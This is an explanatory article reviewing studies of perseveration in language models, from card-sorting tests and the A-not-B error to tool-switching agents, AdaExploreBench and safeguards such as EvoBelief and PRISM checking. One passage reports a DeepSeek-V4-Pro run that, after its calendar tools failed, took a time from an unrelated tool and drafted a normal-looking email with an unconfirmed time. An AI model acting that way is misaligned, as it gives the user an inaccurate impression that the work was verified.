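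Perseveration means continuing to follow a rule that feedback has already shown to be wrong. The match at turn 13 is a perseverative error, but the error at turn 14 is not, because the player is trying out a new rule. Researchers usually count the error at turn 12 as perseverative too, even though the player could not have known that the rule had changed.

A learner can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still perseverate if it wrongly assumes that the hidden rule never changes. Suppose it also believes that one result in ten is wrong. If every card separates colour from shape, each success multiplies the odds for colour by 9, and each later failure divides them by 9. After ten successes, the learner would need ten failures to return to even odds.

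### Human-level, near-optimal or far below people

Three studies from 2025 gave this test to language models and reached very different conclusions. *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (Hao, Alexandre and Yu, 2025) tested three models that accept both text and images, with ten runs of 64 cards per condition. In some runs the models answered directly, and in others they reasoned step by step before answering. The table shows the average number of sets they completed, where a set is ten correct matches in a row. Five sets is about the most that 64 cards allow, and 30 healthy adults averaged 4.73.

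| Model | Direct, images | Direct, text | Step by step, images | Step by step, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.8 | 5.0 |

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 120 people, mostly students. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o4-mini made significantly more correct matches than the people did, and DeepSeek-R1 made about as many as the people.

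de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, found the opposite. Their six open models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, sorted only 27% to 44% of cards correctly. Someone who picked one feature and never changed it would get at least a third right. The models did no better after more turns with the same rule, and their accuracy fell as the dialogue went on. For comparison, the researchers used older studies in which people got 70% to 80% right.

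### What explains the disagreement

The results conflict mostly because the studies differed in whether models could reason before answering. De Langis and colleagues had them reply with only a number, because the human test asks for quick responses and people take about a second. Li and colleagues asked for a brief reason before every choice and included the earlier reasons and results in the prompt.

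Hao and colleagues tested models both with direct answers and with step-by-step reasoning, so their results can be compared with those of the other two studies. Based on the study's error counts, the three models sorted 37% to 39% of the text cards correctly when they answered directly, which is within the range de Langis and colleagues found for different models. With step-by-step reasoning, the same three models sorted 84% to 87% correctly, and the human participants sorted about 85% correctly.

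The most extreme perseveration also appears in the direct answers. GPT-4o completed a first set in only three of its ten text runs. It could not make a perseverative error before that, so its average of 11.6 across all ten runs means an average of almost 39 in those three. Only about 52 cards were left after the first set, so GPT-4o mostly kept using the rule it had learned until the end.

Whether it is fairer to allow or ban written reasoning depends on the purpose of the comparison. A ban makes sense for a study of quick, automatic responses in people and models. Results with reasoning are more relevant to predicting how a model will use a log of past trials, because most systems allow written reasoning.

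Players also received different information about the task. Li and colleagues told both people and models that the rule changed periodically and that errors were a sign to adjust. De Langis and colleagues say their instructions warn about changes, but only one of the three printed versions does so explicitly. The other two just tell the model to try a different rule after a wrong answer.

Their main printed prompt also contains a faulty example of matching by number. The card shows two yellow triangles, but the prompt marks "four green triangles" as correct, which is the match by shape. The example for colour is ambiguous because it pairs two red circles with one red circle, so the cards match in both colour and shape. These flaws may have confused the models at the start, but they probably did not cause the later decline, because by then the models had received dozens of accurate results.

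Models also did worse when the prompt left more rules possible. Hao and colleagues normally told the models that the rule would never combine features. When they removed that sentence, Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 4.8 completed sets to 2.6, GPT-4o from 4.6 to 3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 5.0 to 4.7. Without that instruction, a model can explain a failure by complicating the old rule, for instance to "colour, but only when the shape matches too", instead of abandoning it.

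Switching from text to images mainly hurt the models that misread the cards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified every feature correctly and did only slightly worse with images. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the number of symbols wrong on 2% to 3% of cards and completed about two fewer sets. A misread card can make the right rule appear to fail, and the model then starts searching again.

The test is famous and the models had probably read about it, which could have inflated the good scores. Hao and colleagues therefore disguised it as a task about alien planetary systems, with orbits, atmospheres and moons in place of shapes, colours and numbers. The models again did well with step-by-step reasoning and badly without it, so they weren't relying on the usual cards, though they may have recognised the test's structure.

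It is unclear why DeepSeek-R1, which is built to reason at length, did worse than GPT-4o in the study by Li and colleagues. It is also unclear why accuracy fell over the dialogue in all six models that de Langis and colleagues tested. Accuracy may have fallen because each rule change left another block of outdated trials in the prompt for the model to imitate. The researchers could test this by deleting the older blocks.

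### Does perseveration make the models less human?

Li and colleagues present the pattern of errors as a sign that the models learn differently from people. All the models except DeepSeek-R1 made more perseverative errors than other errors, while the people made fewer.

But an ideal player would show the same pattern as the models. It would make one unavoidable perseverative error after each rule change, then choose between the two remaining features and be wrong half the time. In this version the rule changed after eight correct matches in a row, so over 64 cards an ideal player would make about six perseverative errors and four others. A player can therefore make more perseverative errors than other errors because it rarely makes any other kind.

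The human pattern also varies. The 30 adults in the study by Hao and colleagues averaged about 6.9 perseverative errors and 2.8 other errors, much like the best models. A more useful measure would leave out the first error after each rule change.

### Newer models on the same test

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, tested ten later models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A rule changed after five correct matches in a row, and the harder version added background colour as a fourth feature. A completed rule earned

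5 / (guesses used for that rule)

and an unfinished rule earned zero. The final score is the average over all the rules, so a player who always needs one wrong guess before five right ones scores 0.83.

Eleven adults averaged 0.782 from memory and 0.838 when they could see all their earlier moves and results, as the models always could. The gain was probably modest because the record doesn't include the current rule, so players still had to infer it.

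On text, the best models matched or exceeded the human range. Models did worse on images, where the weaker ones made most of their errors after finding the right rule. Some stopped applying it, and some went back to a rule that feedback had already excluded.

Haznitrama and colleagues also gave the models automatic notes that restated the recent feedback and the current guess about the rule. The notes seemed to help most on the harder image version, but the average gain narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052).

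All versions in which the rule changes after a fixed number of correct answers share a weakness, because a player who counts can predict the change and switch early. De Langis and colleagues keep each rule for 10 to 15 cards regardless of the answers, which makes this harder.

### Carrying over an answer that used to be right

Perseveration can also affect answers that don't depend on a hidden rule. In a classic experiment, an infant watches somebody hide a toy at place A several times and finds it there each time. Then the person hides the toy at place B while the infant watches, and the infant still reaches for A. Psychologists call this the A-not-B error.

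Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning May Not Elicit Trustworthy Reasoning*, used multiple-choice questions to build a version for language models. The correct option was A in every example, but B in the question the model then had to answer. Models that normally did well, such as Llama 3 8B, lost as much as 83.3% of their accuracy on reasoning questions.

The position of the answer is a surface cue here, like the label "cat" in Liu's experiment, and the content of the question should outweigh it. Unlike in card sorting, the model can answer correctly without first noticing a failure, because the prompt contains everything that determines the answer. Llama 3 8B is a small model from 2024, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

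### When an agent's tools stop working

A model that works as an agent may face the same problem when a service it has relied on breaks. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, gave agents three groups of tools for finding a meeting time. All the tools did the same job and took the same inputs, but only one group worked at any moment, and the agents were not told when that group changed. A failed call returned only a failure message, with no reason.

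Each run lasted 90 turns, with a new scheduling request on every turn. Group A worked at first, and group B replaced it after turn 15. After turn 40, Ye continued each run from the same saved state in three ways: B kept working, A worked again, or group C, which had been useless until then, started working. The first branch is a control that measures how often the agent would have failed without the second change.

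The table shows the share of requests the agent completed over the next 25 turns, averaged over 16 runs. A request counted as completed if the agent called a working tool, gathered the other information it needed and did nothing forbidden, such as sending an email without being asked.

| Model | B still works | A works again | C works for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
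| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

Every model had the most trouble when group C took over. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, for instance, completed fewer than half as many requests as in the control. The effect was smallest for GPT-5.5 because it usually kept calling several groups at once, which wasted calls but often included a working tool. Claude Opus 4.8, which Ye tested in only six runs, did the same with group C and completed 99% of requests.

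Low completion had different causes in different models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had settled on B in 12 of its 16 runs before the change to C. When it failed to use C in those runs, it always went back to B, which is perseveration in the strict sense. MiMo-V2.5 had settled on B in only two runs. It mostly mixed A and B and never clearly learned which one worked, so its main problem was finding the rule in the first place.

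In one published run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose group A at the start and ignored both later changes. When its calls failed, it noted "All failed", took a time from a time-zone comparison tool instead, drafted the email and finished. It did the same on all 25 turns after the change. The user would have received a normal-looking draft with a time that no calendar tool had confirmed.

Ye also made the failure message more informative by telling GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro that the tool was temporarily unavailable. Neither model got better at concentrating on the working group, though the test had only four or five runs per model.

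Some models improved much more with an added instruction that told the agent to reuse the tool that had last succeeded, switch groups as soon as it failed, and not mix groups. The table shows how often the agent called no working tool in the periods when C had taken over.

| Model | Standard prompt | With the strategy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 18% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 36% | 0% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 34% | 44% |
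| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 61% | 52% |

GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro could evidently adapt when told how, but didn't do so consistently on their own. The other two models couldn't follow the strategy reliably even when given it. Ye notes that the two models that benefited also score higher on a general capability index, but four models are too few to establish a link.

The wording of the tool descriptions also affected agents' choices. In two other sets of tools, Ye described the groups either as rival providers of the same information or as parts that complete each other. Agents used fewer groups per turn with the "rival" wording in 53 of 64 matched pairs. Most models concentrated more on the group that worked, but in one set Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite narrowed its choice to a group that didn't.

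### Learning the rule again

Card sorting has three candidate rules and the tool test has three groups, so relearning means choosing again from three options. A text version of the game Alchemy requires more than that. Sawyer and colleagues, who also built Feature World, used it to test whether models learn across many rounds. The player applies potions to stones to make them more valuable, and has to work out how each potion changes a stone. The stones vary from round to round but the hidden rules stay the same, so a player who learns them should earn more in later rounds.

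At first, the models didn't improve from one round to the next, even though they had access to their earlier experience. When the researchers had them summarise their observations at regular intervals, some began to learn across rounds and could relearn after the potions' effects changed without warning. Gemini 2.5 did best, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while GPT-4o and o4-mini struggled.

A summary probably helps because the model can compare one statement, such as "The green potion makes stones larger," with the next result more easily than it can compare the same information scattered over five rounds. The automatic notes in card sorting did something similar.

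After a rule changes, a summary can preserve the old rule, much as the note in the gem game preserved one that had never been true. A summary is safer if it records when each observation was made and keeps recent results separate, so that the model can detect when they stop fitting the rule.

### Too soon or too late

In the card and tool tests, feedback is never wrong, so a player should drop a rule at the first clear failure. Real records contain errors as well as rule changes, so a learner that reacts to every failure will abandon good rules. Ignoring isolated failures avoids this but makes the learner slow to notice a change.

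The right balance depends on how common each one is. Suppose a learner was sure of the rule until now, and there is a 1 in 50 chance before each trial that the rule has changed. If it has, the old rule's predictions now come out wrong as often as they used to come out right. The first failure gives

odds of a change = (chance of a change × chance of failure after a change) / (chance of no change × noise rate)

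If one result in ten is wrong, the odds of a change are (0.02 × 0.9) / (0.98 × 0.1), or about 0.18, so noise is still more than five times as likely. The table shows how many failures in a row make a change more likely than noise.

| Noise rate | Failures in a row needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 2 |
| 3 in 10 | 4 |

If the rule changed more often, with a 1 in 10 chance before each trial, a single failure at the middle noise rate would be enough to make the two explanations equally likely. Telling a model that the rule changes periodically therefore gives it information that an ideal learner would use, as well as a reminder to pay attention.

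Models that score well on card sorting may still react too quickly to a "wrong". Li and colleagues fitted a learning formula to each player's choices, in which one number sets how much attention moves away from the chosen feature after a "wrong", with 1 meaning all of it. The average was 0.92 for people and between 0.95 and almost exactly 1 for the models. Such high values are close to ideal when feedback is always right, but if one result in ten were reversed, a player with a value of 1 would drop a correct rule about once every ten trials.

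The strategy prompt in the tool test has the same limitation. "Switch immediately" suits tools that either always work or always fail, but it would make an agent abandon a good service after one dropped connection. Ye suggests making the tools fail at random in future tests, so that no single failure reveals a change. AdaExploreBench already changes its rule partway through, but separating the two mistakes requires a control with the same noise and a fixed rule. If a model leaves the rule as often in the control as it does when the rule changes, it is reacting to noise. If it keeps the old rule as long after a real change as it does in the control, it is perseverating.

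## Using a language model as a controller

A controller, such as a thermostat or a program that assigns jobs to machines, repeatedly observes an environment and chooses actions that affect it. A language model acting as a controller reads each new observation together with the history of past trials, infers a rule or keeps its current one, and chooses an action. The outcome is added to the history, and the loop repeats.

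In most of the tests so far, either someone else chose the trials or the model ran them to find the rule. A controller's trials are mostly a by-product of doing its task, so its current guess at the rule determines what evidence it collects.

### How a wrong rule can go untested

In this invented example, a language model sends each box down one of two conveyor lines in a warehouse. The fast line takes 1 minute, but some boxes jam it, which causes a 30-minute delay. The slow line takes 5 minutes and never jams. Heavy boxes cause the jams, but the model isn't given this information.

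On the first morning, it tries eight boxes on the fast line. Four heavy red ones jam and four light blue ones pass. Colour and weight are confounded, and the model concludes that red boxes jam the line. It sends every red box down the slow line from then on. These are the next hundred boxes:

| Boxes | Line chosen | Result | What the fast line would have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 light blue | Fast | All pass | Pass |
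| 30 heavy red | Slow | All pass | Jam |
| 20 light red | Slow | All pass | Pass |

The log now holds a hundred successes in a row, and the model may well treat them as confirmation of its rule. But the rule "heavy boxes jam the fast line" predicts the same hundred results, so they can't show which rule is right. Sending a light red box down the fast line would test one rule against the other, but the model's rule keeps it from doing so. Keeping light red boxes off the fast line wastes 4 minutes on each one, or 80 minutes per hundred boxes of all kinds.

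If the two rules are equally likely, though, testing a light red box on the fast line takes an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 30 = 15.5 minutes, which is 10.5 more than on the slow line. The test also has a 50% chance of saving 4 minutes on every later light red box, or 2 minutes per box on average, so it is worth running if at least six more such boxes are due. A model that minimises only the time for the current box will never run the test.

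Overcautious rules are the most likely to persist in this way. If the model had wrongly believed that heavy boxes were safe on the fast line, the next jam would have exposed the mistake. A chance event can still expose an overcautious rule. For example, if a heavy blue box arrived, the model would send it down the fast line and cause a jam that its colour rule can't explain.

A model can also keep a pattern in its history going by copying its earlier actions. In *LMAct*, Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues (2025) tested eight 2024 models on simple games and control tasks, giving them up to 512 expert demonstrations. More demonstrations often had little effect, and the models tended to repeat their actions. In the Atari game Phoenix, where holding down the fire button produces only one shot, none of the models outscored random play.

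### AdaExploreBench

The closest published test of the whole loop is AdaExploreBench, which Wang and colleagues released in October 2026. Each of its 256 episodes gives a model an operational role in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity or manufacturing. In one, the model acts as a production planner and decides, for each work order, whether to keep the current sequence, resequence the order within its line, authorise overtime or reroute the order to another line. Every episode has four such actions, ranked by how strongly they intervene.

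Each case has eight numerical fields, such as the remaining labour hours or the recent trend in a line's throughput. Three determine the best action and the other five are distractors. The model receives the range of every field and a list of the four families the rule may come from, but no information about which family applies or which fields matter.

In an additive rule, a weighted sum of the three fields sets the strength of the intervention, so a high value in one can make up for a low value in another. The other families use thresholds. Suppose the three fields are 0.6 above, 0.2 above and 0.3 below their thresholds. A conjunctive rule uses the lowest of these margins, −0.3, and a disjunctive rule uses the highest, 0.6. A lexicographic rule checks the fields in a fixed order and uses the first one that is clearly above or below its threshold.

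An episode has 12 batches of eight cases. Before each batch, the model may invent up to 16 cases, called probes, and learn how good each of the four actions would be for them. It then chooses actions for the real cases and receives its scores. By default, the system afterward deletes the real cases and the chosen actions from the history, leaving only the scores and the probes.

After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, the rule changes without notice. One of the three relevant fields stops mattering, and a former distractor takes its place. Another of the three keeps its importance but reverses direction, so that a high value now calls for a weaker intervention instead of a stronger one, or vice versa.

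The table shows the main results. Calibrated accuracy gives partial credit for actions that are nearly right. Factor recognition falls when a model omits a relevant field or names an irrelevant one. Change recognition applies the same scoring to the model's account of what changed.

| Model | Calibrated accuracy | Factor recognition | Change recognition | Different probes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
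| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 67.3% | 78.3% | 63.7% | 88 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 73.8% | 47.6% | 99 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9% | 78.1% | 44.5% | 113 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7% | 65.9% | 25.9% | 42 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 20.6% | 53.2% | 10.3% | 13 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3% | 39.4% | 13.8% | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 52.5% | 6.3% | 5 |

A player who named all eight fields every time would score 54.5% on factor recognition. The three weakest models scored below this baseline, and GPT-6 Luna scored barely above it.

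Distractors rarely misled the strong models at first. Just before the change, Gemini-3.8-Flash named an irrelevant field in fewer than 2% of episodes, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in about 4% and GPT-6 Sol in about 14%. Their usual mistake was to miss one of the relevant fields. By the end of the episode, the rates of naming an irrelevant field had risen to 18%, 52% and 45%. Many of the new errors probably involve the field that had stopped mattering, a surface cue much like the old rule in card sorting.

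In 36.3% of all episodes, the models gave exactly the same description of the rule before and after the change. For GPT-6 Luna the share was 65.6%. Excluding the two weakest models, whose accuracy was already low, accuracy fell by an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after the change. None of the other six models had fully recovered by the last two batches.

Models had more trouble with reversed fields than with replaced ones. They identified the whole replacement but missed the reversal in 17.7% of episodes, and did the opposite in only 4.1%.

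One published run shows how a model can miss a reversal even after running the right test. In the production planning episode, a falling throughput trend at first called for stronger intervention, as common sense suggests, but after the rule changed, a rising trend did. GPT-6 Sol ran two probes that differed only in this trend. When the trend was rising, overtime scored better and leaving the sequence alone scored slightly worse, which was evidence of the reversal. Resequencing was still the best action in both probes, so this evidence was easy to overlook. GPT-6 Sol then chose the worst of the four options, rerouting an order from a line with steeply falling throughput, and at the end still reported that a falling trend called for stronger intervention.

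### What removing the drift or supplying evidence isolates

Wang and colleagues repeated the test under three other conditions, changing one thing each time. In the first, the rule never changed. In the second, the real cases and the chosen actions stayed in the history. In the third, the model had to run a minimum number of probes before every batch. The table shows the change in calibrated accuracy, in percentage points.

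| Model | No drift | Past cases kept | Forced to probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | +14.7 | +17.5 | +0.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | +12.9 | −3.9 | +1.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +6.1 | +16.4 | −2.8 |
| GPT-6 Sol | +0.6 | +4.7 | −7.9 |
| Average of six models | +6.2 | +9.4 | −2.0 |

The averages also cover Gemma-4-12B and Llama-3.1-8B. Adding Qwen3.5-9B changes them to 5.3, 10.3 and −1.4 points. These comparisons did not include Gemini-3.8-Flash, the best model.

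The first column measures only how much the drift reduced accuracy. GPT-6 Sol seems to have lost almost none, but it ran 99 probes per episode with the drift and 57 without it. The extra probes may have kept its score up.

The second column shows that most models can use evidence they are given. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models' own probes were poorly chosen, since forcing them to run more did not help. That is plausible but not proved, because the kept cases add evidence on top of the probes, and a model forced to meet a quota may choose its extra probes poorly.

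Most real controllers keep a log of what they did, so the second condition is closer to ordinary use than the default. But when the models could see past cases, they hardly ever repeated an old probe to check whether the answer had changed. Qwen3.8-27B cut its probes from 42 to 17 per episode and did worse, perhaps because it relied on cases from before the change.

### When more history helps and when it narrows the search

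Wang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *The Between-Round Decision in Autonomous Research*, built BRED, a system that tries to improve machine-learning programs. After each round of experiments, a language model acts as the controller and chooses whether to start a new approach, extend the best program so far, refine it or stop. The researchers varied how much of the project's record the model could read, and it did better when it could read more.

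| What the model read | Forecasting error (lower is better) | Image classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 0.4299 | 83.71% |
| The last round | 0.4244 | 84.01% |
| The best program and the full log | 0.4172 | 84.63% |

The model without a history also had to restart from the original program every round, so its results reflect the loss of good code as well as information. Comparing one round of history with the full log is a little more informative, but the differences are small, and luck may have affected them because each figure is the best result of a run.

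Unusually, entries in BRED's log are allowed to state what the system tried and how it scored, but not why. The researchers wanted to keep the system from explaining one noisy result and then taking that explanation for granted in later rounds. For most of a run, fixed code also forces the model to start a new approach after three extensions in a row without progress.

Showing a model past trials can also limit what it tries next. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose which combinations of ingredients or amino acids to test next in biochemical experiments. The models wrote about exploring in 92% of their reasoning traces, but they kept choosing combinations that differed in only a few components from ones already in the prompt. Adding an instruction to explore did not change this.

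The researchers then removed the list of past results from the prompt. The language model could still learn from the data through a statistical tool, which fitted a model to the results and recommended candidates. The language model's choices now ranged about as widely as those of a standard statistical method that explores at random in proportion to its uncertainty. Its choices also better matched its stated intention to explore.

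With wider exploration, performance rose on some datasets and fell on others, and the researchers could not establish an overall difference. Staying close to past successes works well when the best candidates resemble each other.

When the history was removed, BRED's model lost all access to what earlier rounds had found, while the biochemical model lost only the raw list. BRED's model also chose a general direction from a menu that included starting afresh, whereas the biochemical models had to name specific candidates, with dozens of earlier ones in front of them to imitate. A sensible controller might therefore keep the evidence but present it in a form that is harder to copy, as the periodic summaries in Alchemy did.

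### Encoding a structure without using it

A model may also learn the right structure from its history and still not act on it. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, arranged unrelated words on a hidden grid and gave models a long sequence in which each word was next to the previous one on the grid. In the four open models whose internal activity the researchers could inspect, neighbouring words came to have similar representations as the sequence grew longer, so the models had encoded the layout.

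The researchers then tested whether the models could use the layout they had worked out. After the walk, the prompt gave a few examples of a simple rule, such as "answer with the word two steps below", and then a new word. The open models did badly, scoring about 40% at best on the rules for the smaller grid. When the prompt listed every word's coordinates instead, some exceeded 75% on the same rules. They could therefore learn the rule but couldn't apply it to a layout they had worked out themselves.

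GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which reason at length before answering, had some success when the words formed a line but failed on grids. Both Gemini models answered almost perfectly when given the coordinates. Outsiders cannot inspect these models' internal activity, so it is unclear whether they had encoded the grid. When asked to describe the layout behind a walk, they usually mentioned a grid of the right size, but that takes much less information than placing each word correctly.

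Finding the right rule in a controller model's internal activity is therefore weak evidence that the model will act on it. Having the model write the rule down before it acts might help, since the models did much better when the prompt included the layout, but only if it writes down the right rule.

### Hidden rules and noise in one game

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) combines several of these difficulties in one game. The player must collect three keys and leave through a door while seeing only the nearby part of a grid. Up to a fifth of the visible cells may be misreported, and moves sometimes fail. The environment changes every 25 steps, and after 100 steps the player's actions become less reliable or carry a larger penalty.

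The grid also has tiles with a hidden rule. If the player has plenty of energy, using a tile produces a key half the time. If energy is low and a hazard is next to the tile, the tile becomes a hazard. Otherwise it becomes an empty cell. The relevant feature is the player's energy rather than a property of the tile, so a player who first tries one when low on energy could wrongly conclude that these tiles are useless.

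| Model | 6×6 grid | 8×8 grid | 10×10 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Qwen3-235B, without extended reasoning | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Each figure comes from 50 games, so its margin of error is roughly 14 percentage points either way, and the order of the first four models could easily be due to chance. The scores also understate the players' skill, because even a player who knew all the rules would sometimes lose. By default, only two keys lie on the grid, so the player must get the third from a rule tile or from a cell whose contents are still undecided. Two rule tiles used with plenty of energy yield at least one key in 75% of games.

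Qwen3 failed for a different reason. It used most of its energy early by interacting with tiles, and it hardly looked around first. The researchers also say that some models committed too early to a guess about the hidden rules. They tried to measure each difficulty separately, but with only five games per setting, one lucky game raises a score by 20 points. Their finding that noise sometimes helps is therefore very uncertain.

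### Making a rule earn its influence

A system can limit the damage from a wrong inference by not acting on a new rule until the rule has passed a test. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which every rule has the form "under this condition, this action has this result". A surprising outcome can suggest a rule but can't count as evidence for it. In most of the paper's experiments, a rule needs support from at least two episodes and two different objects before the system can use it.

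At least one supporting trial must also be independent of any decision the rule influenced. This addresses the warehouse problem, where the model's rule produced all hundred successes that seemed to confirm it. When a counterexample appears, the system first narrows the rule to the cases that the remaining evidence supports. If too little evidence remains, the system stops using the rule until there is new support for it. After repeated counterexamples, the system may drop the rule altogether.

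The researchers tested this in a grid world where one of three keys opens a door. The blue key works for 20 episodes, then the green one works instead, with no announcement. The red key matches the door's colour but never works. Two versions add other unexpected rules, such as a box that the player can lift only when the door is shut. The comparison system used the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, but no learned rule could affect its choices.

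| Version | No learned rules: before and after the switch | EvoBelief: before and after the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Box lifts only with the door shut | 0% and 0% | 61.7% and 95.0% |
| Door needs unlocking and opening separately | 1.7% and 0% | 78.3% and 81.7% |
| Easier version | 48.3% and 50.0% | 83.3% and 78.3% |

In the first version, EvoBelief did better after the switch because it had used many of the early episodes for experiments. Its advantage did not depend on familiar names. In further tests of the two harder versions on new layouts, EvoBelief solved 80.8% of episodes when the researchers scrambled the names of all colours and rooms, compared with 7.1% for the system without learned rules. When they switched off the deliberate experiments, EvoBelief's success rate fell to about that of the system without learned rules, because ordinary work alone never gave the important rules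 independent support.

In the household game ALFWorld, the same approach raised the success rate from 42.5% to 66.4% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 44.8% to 76.1% with GPT-5.4. The advantage shrank to between 11 and 22 points when both systems could also look up past episodes, because those episodes supplied some of the same information.

EvoBelief requires extra computation and preparation. It made about 8.5 model calls per decision in the grid world, and its experiments used up moves that it could have used for the task. It also relied heavily on code that the researchers wrote for each environment to turn observations into rules and count the evidence. The results therefore don't show that a language model would keep its own rules organized if asked to.

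*When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar test to the lessons an agent writes for itself after a task. The system runs the agent with and without a new lesson on 8 cases where the lesson should help, 16 designed to make the lesson fail, and 16 that the agent could already solve. It keeps the lesson only if it helps on the first group and does almost no harm on the other two. If the lesson helps but is too broad, the system may narrow it once and test it again.

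With the 16 cases designed to make lessons fail, the share of kept lessons that were harmful fell from 10.6% to 3.6%, and success on a set of web tasks rose from 37.4% to 39.8%. In one run, the system kept 104 of 380 proposed lessons. It rejected 101 that a check for usefulness alone would have accepted, because they had helped on the first group of cases. On average, these lessons failed 22.8% of the cases designed to expose them.

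Some bad lessons still pass. The 5% limit on failures allows none in 16 cases, but a lesson that fails one time in ten has a 19% chance of passing all 16. Testing also adds up to 240 runs per task, because the system considers up to three lessons and runs 40 cases twice for each. The system also needs an automatic way to tell whether each run succeeded, which many jobs lack.

### Checking the plan before it runs

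The model can instead write the controller in advance, and a separate program can check it. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Arya, Mora and colleagues (2026) had language models write short ordered lists of rules, such as "allow any move that avoids walls, leads towards the next goal and cannot slip into the path of the moving obstacle". The program PRISM then calculated the probability that a robot following the list would meet each requirement.

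In the grid world, a move goes in the intended direction 70% of the time and otherwise slips to one side. The robot must reach each of three goals with a probability of at least 0.8, and avoid a moving obstacle on the way to each with a probability of at least 0.7. Where the rules allow several moves, PRISM assumes the worst choice. If a list of rules misses any of these thresholds, the system reports to the language model where it failed. With one early list, the robot had only a 0.187 chance of avoiding the obstacle on the way to the first goal. The report identified a rule that allowed a risky move, and the model added the missing condition.

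The finished lists passed the check on about 90% of new grids, compared with at most 77% for controllers from other learning methods. Checking a stored list was 15 to 103 times faster than computing a new controller for each grid. When no stored list passes, the system prompts the language model for a new one, and if that list also fails, it normally postpones the job.

This is the strongest of the three safeguards, but it covers less. PRISM needs a correct description of how the environment behaves, including the probability of a slip, and a model that has to infer a hidden rule doesn't have that description. In the warehouse, a plan that sent all red boxes down the slow line would pass any check for jams but still waste 80 minutes per hundred boxes. EvoBelief could try a light red box on the fast line, because the result would change a later decision.

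### Simulated and physical systems

None of these studies tested a deployed or physical controller. The scenarios in AdaExploreBench are synthetic, though three reviewers found a sample of them realistic. The grid worlds and the household game are simulations. Tang and colleagues used benchmark versions of websites and apps, and PRISM checked mathematical models of robots. The biochemical study is somewhat closer to practice because it looked up the result of each chosen experiment in an existing dataset. BRED trained real programs and measured how well they worked, but a bad decision wasted only computing time.

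EvoBelief describes two complications expected outside simulations. Real outcomes vary by chance, so a statistical test would have to replace the fixed number of supporting trials. Some experiments are also expensive or impossible to undo, and would need risk limits or a person's approval.

The second complication changes what a good controller should do. If a jam in the warehouse broke the fast line and wasted 3,000 minutes instead of 30, trying a light red box would be worthwhile only if about 750 more light red boxes were still to come. With fewer, the model would do better to keep its untested rule about red boxes, even though the rule is wrong.
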